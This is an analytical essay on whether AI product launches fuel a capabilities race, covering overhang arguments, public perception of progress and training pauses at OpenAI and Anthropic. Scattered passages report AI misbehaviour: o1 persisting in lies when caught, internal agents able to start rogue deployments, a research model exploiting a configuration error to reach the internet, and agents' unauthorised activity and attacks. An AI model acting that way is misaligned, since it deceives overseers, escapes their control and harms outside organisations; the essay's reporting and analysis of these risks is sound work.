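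The objection is stronger for later alarms. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He was reacting to an incident, but one that much weaker models could not have caused. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. If the most important laws come only then, their timing will depend mainly on capability, and the head start from 2023 will have mattered less.

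#### Would the race have happened anyway?

The Slack argument is uneven because it depends on something else alarming the public without the release, but nothing else starting the race. A product impressive enough to frighten voters would probably have excited investors too. One commenter thought the hype and funding were inevitable, and preferred them early, while there was still time to control the results.

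There is some reason to treat the response and the acceleration differently, because the race depended partly on which company launched the product. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI let it threaten Google's search business within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. A chatbot from a company without such a partner might have worried the public just as much while putting less pressure on Google.

#### What drives progress

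Another participant explained the disagreement with two deliberately unrealistic models. In one, advanced AI arrives as soon as computing power is cheap enough. OpenAI's products can't change that date, so *a* is zero and an early product is a useful warning. In the other, progress depends on a series of ideas that people have to find more or less in order. Finding one sooner brings all the later ones forward, including the dangerous ones, so *d* equals *a* and the warning is no help.

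The participant thought reality was closer to the second model, and guessed that OpenAI had brought ChatGPT-like systems forward by three to seven years. That guess covers OpenAI's whole bet on larger models and RLHF, so it isn't comparable to the estimates of weeks for the launch alone.

Neither model describes the launch of ChatGPT well. ChatGPT contained few new ideas, so it didn't bring forward much of the series. But the growth in computing power available to developers has depended partly on their products, because investors paid for far more of it after they saw what AI could do. This dependence is also a problem for the main argument that faster progress is safer.

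### The overhang argument

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman defended releasing AI products, arguing that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and make rules. He also thought AI would be safest if it arrived soon but then improved slowly. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* quotes his reason: an early arrival would probably mean a slower takeoff (the rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it) "due to less of a compute overhang".

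Chips can accumulate and improve even while AI developers hold back. Suppose every developer stopped training larger models for two years while the world's AI computing power kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025. Afterwards, they could use nine times as much computing power without taking a larger share of the world's chips. Developers usually increase the computing power used for training fivefold each year, so a ninefold increase is worth about 1.4 years of progress. They could therefore quickly regain most of the two years, and researchers would have little time to study the intermediate models.

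In *Sam Altman*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter took Altman to mean a much longer delay. After ten years, chips might be so good that a small group could build dangerous AI on a modest cluster. Another commenter objected that the overhang was already large, since developers in 2023 could buy far more computing power than they were using. That seems right, because one estimate from April 2023 put the cost of a large language model's final training run at about $40 million, and Google or Microsoft could have spent many times that without waiting for better chips.

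Scott Alexander applied the argument to public alarm. He thought a frightening incident might eventually unite governments and companies, and that it would be much better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before. Faster progress now might bring the incident forward more than it brings superintelligence forward, making *d* larger than *a*. But he doubted that developers could trade time now for more time later, or that companies and governments would use it well.

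An overhang can also exist in people's beliefs, as in Christiano's warning about a late rush of spending. He guessed that faster progress had been good on balance until about GPT-3, because it gave people more time to respond. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that removing an overhang is hard to distinguish from discovering new capabilities. A researcher who finds a better way to use an existing model may see this as revealing what the model could already do, but the method also gives other developers something to build on.

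#### Whether technologies catch up after a pause

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies in which an outside event stopped progress, which then caught up unusually fast. It searched several hundred graphs and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War turned industry to other work but also produced jet engines. Once drivers put these in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to the old trend.

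AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave stricter rules behind. Investors and skilled people move to other fields. Suppliers have less reason to improve an important part if their main customer stops buying it. Jet engines improved without demand from racing drivers, who bought almost none, but AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips.

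This is good evidence against assuming that a pause will produce a large jump. But few of these technologies attracted nearly as much money and competition as AI, so it is weaker evidence that a pause in AI would not lead to a jump.

Grace would rather start from the simple view that slowing a dangerous technology is good. She accepts that faster progress now could be safer, since smoother progress makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead and helps people make better decisions, but she thinks the question could go either way. Every year of delay gives researchers another year of work and gives politics and public opinion a chance to change. Speeding up a dangerous technology to make it safer requires a specific theory to be right, and could go terribly if it is wrong. Her preference is reasonable given how little evidence there is for overhang.

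#### The chips built since 2023

The AI boom has weakened Altman's argument. An early release can reduce the later overhang only if the supply of chips grows at about the same rate regardless of what developers show the public. But ChatGPT was probably one cause of the surge in chip sales in 2023. If showing the public less progress had led to fewer chips, the later jump would also have been smaller.

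OpenAI has itself added to the supply of compute. Altman tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, and commenters on his post asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would do that. In a later comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, its writer noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

Chips aren't an overhang while developers are using them for their largest training runs, but most of the world's AI compute goes to other work. In 2023, a developer that wanted to train a far larger model would often have had to order chips and wait for a data centre. Now it may be able to rent or reassign existing chips, so capabilities could jump faster after a pause than they could have in 2023.

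This makes slowing down harder just as OpenAI has become more open to it. In 2026 the company said AI development may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it, according to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests companies could use the computing power freed by a slowdown to serve existing models or do safety research. Either would be better than leaving chips idle, and safety research could make the next models less dangerous. But companies would still have a reason to buy chips, and they could use them all for training once the limits ended. An agreement to slow down would therefore need to control how quickly companies speed up again.

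## Whether the most visible capabilities are the dangerous ones

In 2023 investors and the public reacted mostly to ChatGPT's ability to write and hold a conversation. An AI system would need other abilities to cause a catastrophe. If people mainly notice harmless abilities, a harmless product can set off a race while a dangerous ability develops with little public reaction.

### What people notice and what could do great harm

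Five capabilities could contribute most directly to a catastrophe. An AI that automates AI research could improve the other four faster than anyone can test them. An AI skilled at cyberattacks threatens power grids and hospitals, and one skilled at biological design could help someone make a pathogen worse than any in nature. An AI that can act alone for days can do damage before anybody checks on it, and one that deceives its developers may keep them from ever discovering the damage.

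People notice a capability most easily when they can try it themselves, judge the result at a glance and see what it means for their work or identity. ChatGPT met all three conditions. Hardly anyone could play against AlphaGo, but it met the other two, since everyone could see who had won and Go matters a great deal in East Asia. Progress on graduate-level science questions meets none of them for most people because, as Lovely (2025) points out in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, they don't do graduate-level science.

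Dangerous capabilities tend to be hard to notice. A layperson can't tell code for a working cyberattack from gibberish, and the target of a successful deception doesn't notice it.

The table sorts some well-known cases. "Danger" here means only a direct contribution to catastrophe, so the left column includes systems that have done real harm on a smaller scale.

| | Little direct danger | Could contribute directly to catastrophe |
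|---|---|---|
| **Widely noticed** | ChatGPT; image and video generators | Coding agents; the cyber skills of 2026 models |
| **Little noticed by the public** | AlphaFold; OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts | The first reasoning models |

METR measures AI models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a human would need. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives this length as 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A system like that can't run a serious cyberattack by itself.

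Image and video generators are highly visible because anyone can judge a picture, and illustrators and actors immediately saw a threat to their work. People have used these systems to commit fraud and make fake nudes. A fake video might conceivably worsen a crisis between two states, but much else would have to go wrong before it led to catastrophe.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists certainly noticed it, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but most people have no use for a protein's shape. Its danger is borderline because related methods help to design new proteins, though most of the work of making a weapon remains after a protein's shape is known.

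On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Newspaper readers can understand the news of the release but can't judge the proofs. The placing of these manuscripts is the least certain in the table. The theorems are harmless, but a model that can reason this well could probably do much of the work of AI research, so the model may belong on the right even though its manuscripts belong on the left.

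OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They work through a problem at length before answering, and to a casual user they looked like slower chatbots. Almost a year later, only 7% of ChatGPT's "Plus" subscribers and fewer than 1% of its free users used a reasoning model on a given day, according to Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025). Yet the method used to train these models later made AI agents much better at coding and hacking. Lovely also reports that o1 was far more likely than other models to keep lying when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, caught it in a lie.

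**Coding agents.** These programs write, run and correct code for long stretches without help. Programmers and investors noticed them, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 coding and similar work had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and in October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had been doubling about every month. Most voters have never used a coding agent, so these programs attract money without causing much alarm, which is bad if the aim is to reduce risk.

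The public learned of AI's cyber skills from news about Mythos and the break-ins of 2026, and hardly from experience. Polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. But the skills are real. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the fixes reach users. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

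Both entries in the upper right are recent. For the first two years after ChatGPT, the public mostly saw the harmless side of AI.

### Progress that the public missed

Epoch AI tracks overall progress with its Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. A model needs results on at least four of the index's more than three dozen benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

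| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (updated version) | June 2023 | 113 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

Since the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview came out, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The best score now rises each year by about as much as the 13-point difference between GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3.5 in the table.

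The slower series includes models released as late as February 2025, so this isn't quite a before-and-after comparison. An earlier Epoch AI analysis compared the best models of any kind and also found that the rate of progress had almost doubled. But it dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so either something else contributed or the data can't date the change precisely. Ho and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Even a doubling, however, is small compared with fivefold annual growth in compute, so it barely changes the estimate of how much sooner ChatGPT made advanced AI arrive.

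Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. That is a good reason to doubt that AI improved twice as fast at writing novels or managing people. The caveat is less reassuring about catastrophe, because much of AI research is easy to check, and so is hacking, where an attack either gets into the computer or fails.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but Lovely found that many mainstream news sites still had not mentioned it weeks later. Around the time of the announcement, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Wired ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between August 2024 and June 2025.

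### The reception of GPT-5

The gap between impressions and measurements was widest in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. New Scientist said its modest gains suggested that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport advised readers to turn their attention, for now, from technology leaders' claims to things that mattered more in their lives. According to Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, the odds bettors gave OpenAI of having the best model at month's end fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. That bet was about OpenAI's position among its rivals, so it is weak evidence about AI as a whole.

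By most measures, GPT-5 was about as good as the trend predicted. Its score of 150 is almost exactly what a rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini would produce. METR found that it could do programming tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes, compared with five minutes for GPT-4. Epoch AI calculates that the length of these tasks grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that both increases fit the long-term trend.

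The critics had a point about the shorter term. GPT-5 scored only three points more than o3, which was less than four months old. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, noted at the time that the model trailed a Claude model on a test of software skill and Grok 4 on a test of abstract puzzles. Understanding AI argued that OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which was a real leap.

Obsolete attributes much of the disappointment with GPT-5 to what people compared it with. GPT-4 had followed much older technology, but GPT-5 followed many models that competitors had rushed out in the previous few months because of the race ChatGPT started. If that is right, racing makes progress less noticeable by dividing it into smaller steps.

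OpenAI also made mistakes. The part of ChatGPT that chooses a model for each question broke on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025)). OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o without warning, which caused the largest user backlash in its history, according to Platformer. Few people saw the main improvement. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose, but only to 7%.

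People may also notice little further improvement in ordinary conversations with AI. In Axios' *Sam Altman*, Altman says that models have "already saturated the chat use case" but are still improving rapidly. Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025) similarly divides AI's uses into those where it is already too good to improve much and hard problems where users will wait years to see the benefit.

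#### Who believed that AI had stalled

The stock market barely reacted to the launch of GPT-5, and use of OpenAI's models went up, according to Zvi in *GPT-5*. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that within two weeks of the launch Altman was predicting that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

Zvi calls the episode the reverse of what happened with DeepSeek's R1, which had a popular app, a misleadingly low reported cost and good timing. R1 scored 140 on Epoch AI's index, three points below o1, and set off the one-day crash in Nvidia's shares. GPT-5 scored ten points higher than R1 but moved the market very little.

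Washington may have been easier to convince. Dave Kasten, who campaigns for AI safety, wrote that people there were already asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Obsolete links this mood to the government's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. Zvi objects that officials had chosen their course long before and were using GPT-5 as a talking point. The dates support Zvi here, because the government reversed its ban in July, before GPT-5 came out. The disappointment may still have made it easier to ignore people who wanted stricter rules.

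If so, a badly received product reduced concern about AI without reducing investment in it. This is only one episode, but the difference may have arisen because investors in 2025 could look at sales, while most officials had only headlines and a chatbot to go by.

### Models that outsiders never see

According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), OpenAI had a model that was better at mathematics than GPT-5 while critics were writing that AI had stalled. The model had performed at gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition, and OpenAI did not plan to release it for months.

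Developers often use such models themselves before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this internal deployment is hard for outsiders to see. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. Internal use produces none of this, so outsiders learn only what the company tells them. Releasing the model doesn't fully solve the problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may use a model it already sells for sensitive internal work, such as training its successor.

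The gap between public and private models has varied. ChatGPT ran on technology that was nearly a year old. Obsolete describes how competition then pushed developers to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. In late 2026 the gap is large again. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Outsiders know these models mainly from their output, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, and from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

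For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen thought companies or governments would increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. The most common reason was that releasing them would help competitors. Many also mentioned scarce compute, because chips that serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But ten participants expected the need for revenue and investment to push companies to release models. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the group may have been unusually interested in the subject.

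A secret model can't alarm lawmakers or set off a new investment boom by impressing the public, but it can still bring dangerous AI closer by speeding up its developer's research. A company that needs money can also describe its best model to investors in private, so they may know more about it than lawmakers do.

A few outsiders have access to companies' internal models. Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any person knowing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover internal use. Kwon and Casper note that both laws require companies to write confidential quarterly summaries of its risks, but neither requires an independent check.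 The federal bill they examined could be enforced only after a company released its system.

Confidential reports let developers warn officials without spurring competitors on. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a developer announced it was moving much of its compute to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. They propose that developers give such details to regulators and trusted auditors, and publish only a summary.

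### Whether the distinction matters

One objection to sorting capabilities into visible and dangerous ones is that the same models and the same money produce both. A company can spend its chatbot profits on building an automated researcher, and the chatbot may already have most of the abilities that researcher would need.

Much of this is true. By September 2026, Epoch AI had separate indices for different skills, and GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If those scales are comparable, the gap equals about five months of progress, so the two skills have advanced nearly together. General models are also spreading into specialised science. In October, 17% of biology preprints (papers that researchers post before formal review) acknowledged help from language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

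But popularity can also draw resources away from frontier development. Altman said that OpenAI could have built another giant model in 2025 but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it made GPT-5 cheap to run instead. Having hundreds of millions of chatbot users was therefore one reason OpenAI didn't build the largest model it could. Some impressive systems are also narrow. A better image generator brings in money but doesn't make a model better at hacking.

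The case that visible capabilities lead to dangerous ones is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2022. ChatGPT's success led to dangerous capabilities only indirectly, through what developers did with the money. Customers now pay directly for coding agents that can act autonomously for long periods, an ability that is itself close to the dangerous ones.

Public concern carries over from one capability to another less easily than investment does. Money earned from one capability can easily pay for another, but a law written for one often doesn't cover another. A ban on fake nudes does nothing about cyberattacks, though the same investment boom may have paid for the chips used for both. Delaney and Acharya complain that policymakers debate chatbots and deepfakes while the most advanced AI is developed in private. Some people did generalise in 2023, when GPT-4 led scientists to warn that AI could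 cause human extinction. But if most concern stays limited to what people have seen, harmless visible capabilities do more to speed up AI than to make it safer.

### Judging a harmless but impressive capability

A developer that asks only whether a new product could hurt someone will miss most of the indirect risk. It should also ask whether the product's success would fund more general models. A popular video generator built on a specialised model would probably add less to the risk than an equally popular office assistant that can work unaided for hours, even if neither could do serious harm directly.

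The audience also matters, because an ability that excites investors but means nothing to voters brings money without scrutiny. The developer can partly correct this by publishing evidence of the model's more dangerous skills at the same time, as Anthropic did when it disclosed Mythos's leap in cyber skills before releasing the model. But such evidence can also encourage competitors to raise more money. Anthropic's disclosure reportedly helped persuade DeepSeek's founder to raise billions.

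Finally, a product can make people's view of AI less accurate. Many users seem to have found GPT-5 disappointing and concluded that AI had stopped improving. A demonstration can make people's view more accurate without hurting anyone. Lovely reports that supporters and opponents of regulation commonly believe the US government won't act without a "warning shot", and suggests that a credible display of a dangerous capability might be enough.

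## What delaying or withholding a release achieves

A developer that worries about setting off a race can withhold an impressive system. Several developers have withheld systems since 2019, usually for a few months and often for other reasons. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began to delay training.

### Four ways to hold back

Delaying a release postpones the moment when a new capability surprises the public and investors, but only until someone else releases something similar. If a rival does so three months after the planned release date, the delay has gained three months at most.

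A developer can also limit access to chosen customers or researchers. This makes misuse harder and gives defenders time to prepare, so it mainly addresses direct effects. It does much less to reduce investment and racing, because a company usually has to explain why most people can't use its new model, and investors and rivals can learn most of what they need to know from that explanation.

Keeping results secret goes further than withholding a release. It keeps investors from getting excited about a model and makes the model harder for competitors to copy. But it also keeps the news from voters and lawmakers, so it reduces public concern as well as racing.

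If a company delays training, its existing models still attract money and competitors, but the more dangerous model arrives later. Of the four measures, only a training delay reduces what a model can do inside the company. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release once a model reaches "High" capability. At "Critical" capability, it requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

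### Models held back before ChatGPT

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story convincingly, but published only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing time.

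The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. It also drew attention, which OpenAI wasn't trying to avoid. Newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release, and the model probably became better known than if OpenAI had put it all online at once.

#### LaMDA

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, but didn't let the public try it until August 2022, and then only in a narrow test app. It held back mostly to protect its reputation. Executives told staff in December 2022 that people expect correct answers from Google, so the company had more to lose than a start-up did from a chatbot that makes things up.

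Google's delay was probably the most effective, although Google wasn't trying to prevent a race. It ended less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when Google announced Bard. Companies that hold back a release for commercial reasons tend to stop doing so once a competitor changes the commercial situation.

Google also couldn't stop its staff from leaving and releasing chatbots elsewhere. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA and wanted Google to release it, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

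#### Claude

Claude is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model to avoid a race. Anthropic finished training it in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports that Amodei chose to do more safety testing instead of launching it because he worried about triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The race had already begun by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

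Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In a later podcast interview, which NDTV reported, he guessed that the world had "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

Delaying the boom by a few months delays dangerous AI by less than that. Christiano estimates that making AI look a year more advanced brings powerful AI half a year closer. At that rate, Anthropic's three months of silence about Claude postponed powerful AI by about six weeks. This may be an overestimate, because Anthropic had no partner like Microsoft to threaten Google's search business.

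The delay may also have partly defeated its own purpose, though this is unconfirmed. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that a rumour spread through OpenAI the previous autumn that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders ordered their own shortly afterwards. This fits Roose's account of executives who feared that a rival would upstage them. But nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders knew much about Claude, or that the rumour determined the launch date, and people who worked on the launch remember other motives.

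If the rumour did matter, whether Anthropic delayed the boom or hastened it depends on what it would have done instead. Suppose that without the rumour OpenAI would have waited for GPT-4 in March 2023. Building Claude and holding it back then delayed the boom by three months compared with launching Claude in August 2022, but brought the boom forward by three and a half months compared with never building Claude. In that case OpenAI knew enough to fear Claude but didn't know that Anthropic meant to withhold it. A public promise to wait might have reassured OpenAI, if OpenAI had believed it, but would also have made Claude's existence public.

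### GPT-4 and acceleration risk

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The system card, a safety report published with the model, has a section on "acceleration risk", the risk that a launch starts a race, lowers safety standards and shortens AI timelines. That is nearly the whole argument that visible capabilities raise risk indirectly. OpenAI cited acceleration risk as one reason it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before the launch.

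It also asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would change the risk. They predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and if it publicised the model more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI didn't wait, and it noted that quiet publicity had had a limited effect in recent launches, especially when a new ability is easy to use. This seems to refer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched as a modest "research preview".

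OpenAI deserves some credit for asking the question. But it was cautious about the wrong model, at least for indirect effects. While testing GPT-4, it released ChatGPT, which was built on older technology and started the boom. GPT-4 wasn't fully withheld either, since Microsoft's new Bing had been running on an early version for five weeks before the official launch, though Microsoft confirmed this only afterwards.

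### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Many people who follow AI safety believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, a broader commitment than holding back one chatbot. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public, and critics accused it of breaking that promise.

Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's early backers, and the writer Gwern Branwen both said they got this impression from talking to Amodei. As Branwen understood the policy, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but wouldn't sell anything better than its rivals already sold.

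No written promise of this kind has come to light. The closest is a March 2023 statement of Anthropic's views, in which the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, would be careful about demonstrating them, and had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The statement sets no rule that Anthropic could be caught breaking, though a reader could easily mistake it for a policy of staying behind. Most likely, Amodei's listeners mistook an intention he described for a commitment.

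Anthropic's supposed promise not to release models better than its competitors' would have been sensible. A product that only matches its competitors surprises nobody, so it should do little to start a boom, and Anthropic could still have studied its best models in private. But it would have given up a good deal of revenue, and perhaps the money it needed to train those models.

Amodei now defends Anthropic's lead on the grounds that it gives the company more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but he concedes in a footnote to his November 2026 essay that a company can also exert some of this influence from behind. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to the footnote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's lead induces other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate. If he is right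 about the practices, Anthropic would have done better to be in second place.

### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

News of Mythos spread even though most people could not use the model. Fortune wrote about it in March, after Anthropic left a draft announcement where outsiders could find it, and in April Anthropic described the model's hacking skills in detail. This news was reportedly enough to make DeepSeek's founder look for investors.

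The limit may well have reduced misuse, but it did little to stop rivals from reacting. If Anthropic had said nothing, the maintainers of other software would have had no reason to hurry.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had a different purpose. The company was trying to keep its models under control while it trained them.

On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed work on Astra and stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

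Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown, prompted by Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this late stage of training, a model learns from the results of its attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued.

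OpenAI used the time to cut risky work off from the internet and to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring raises an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI, which is short of chips, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. It wrote that the new standards had also greatly delayed its research.

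The repairs did not last long. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several unknown flaws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

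Delaying a release is not enough once models can act by themselves. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face had never been on sale. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Still, each pause followed an alarming discovery and lasted until OpenAI had dealt with it. A company can justify such a pause to its investors much more easily than a slowdown to avert dangers nobody has yet seen.

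### The pacing debate of late 2026

More than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to press reports listed by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not say when anyone should use them. Their request was more modest than that of the 2023 pause letter, whose signatories had asked laboratories to stop.

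Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
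3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators don't slow anything down themselves, but they would let rivals check that a promise to go slowly is real. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing requires this kind of check.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with principles for a law. He wants risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he wants the government to be able to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to stop AI from designing its own successors faster than people can follow.

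He also announced steps by Anthropic. The company has delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

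Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day. The essay may not have contributed to the rise, but there was no sign that investors punished the company.

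#### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

When Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the training delay into their model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. They think this estimate is slightly too low.

The main reason is that Anthropic has delayed a training run, not its research. During those six weeks its staff can keep looking for better methods, with help from the models they already have, and the run can then use whatever they find. Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had been ready six weeks earlier.

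A rough calculation gives the same result if the new model would make research 6% faster than existing models do. Going without it for 42 days would then lose 0.06 × 42, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% was chosen to match the estimate, and the AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, but the calculation shows that the loss depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it made research 50% faster, the same delay would lose three weeks of progress.

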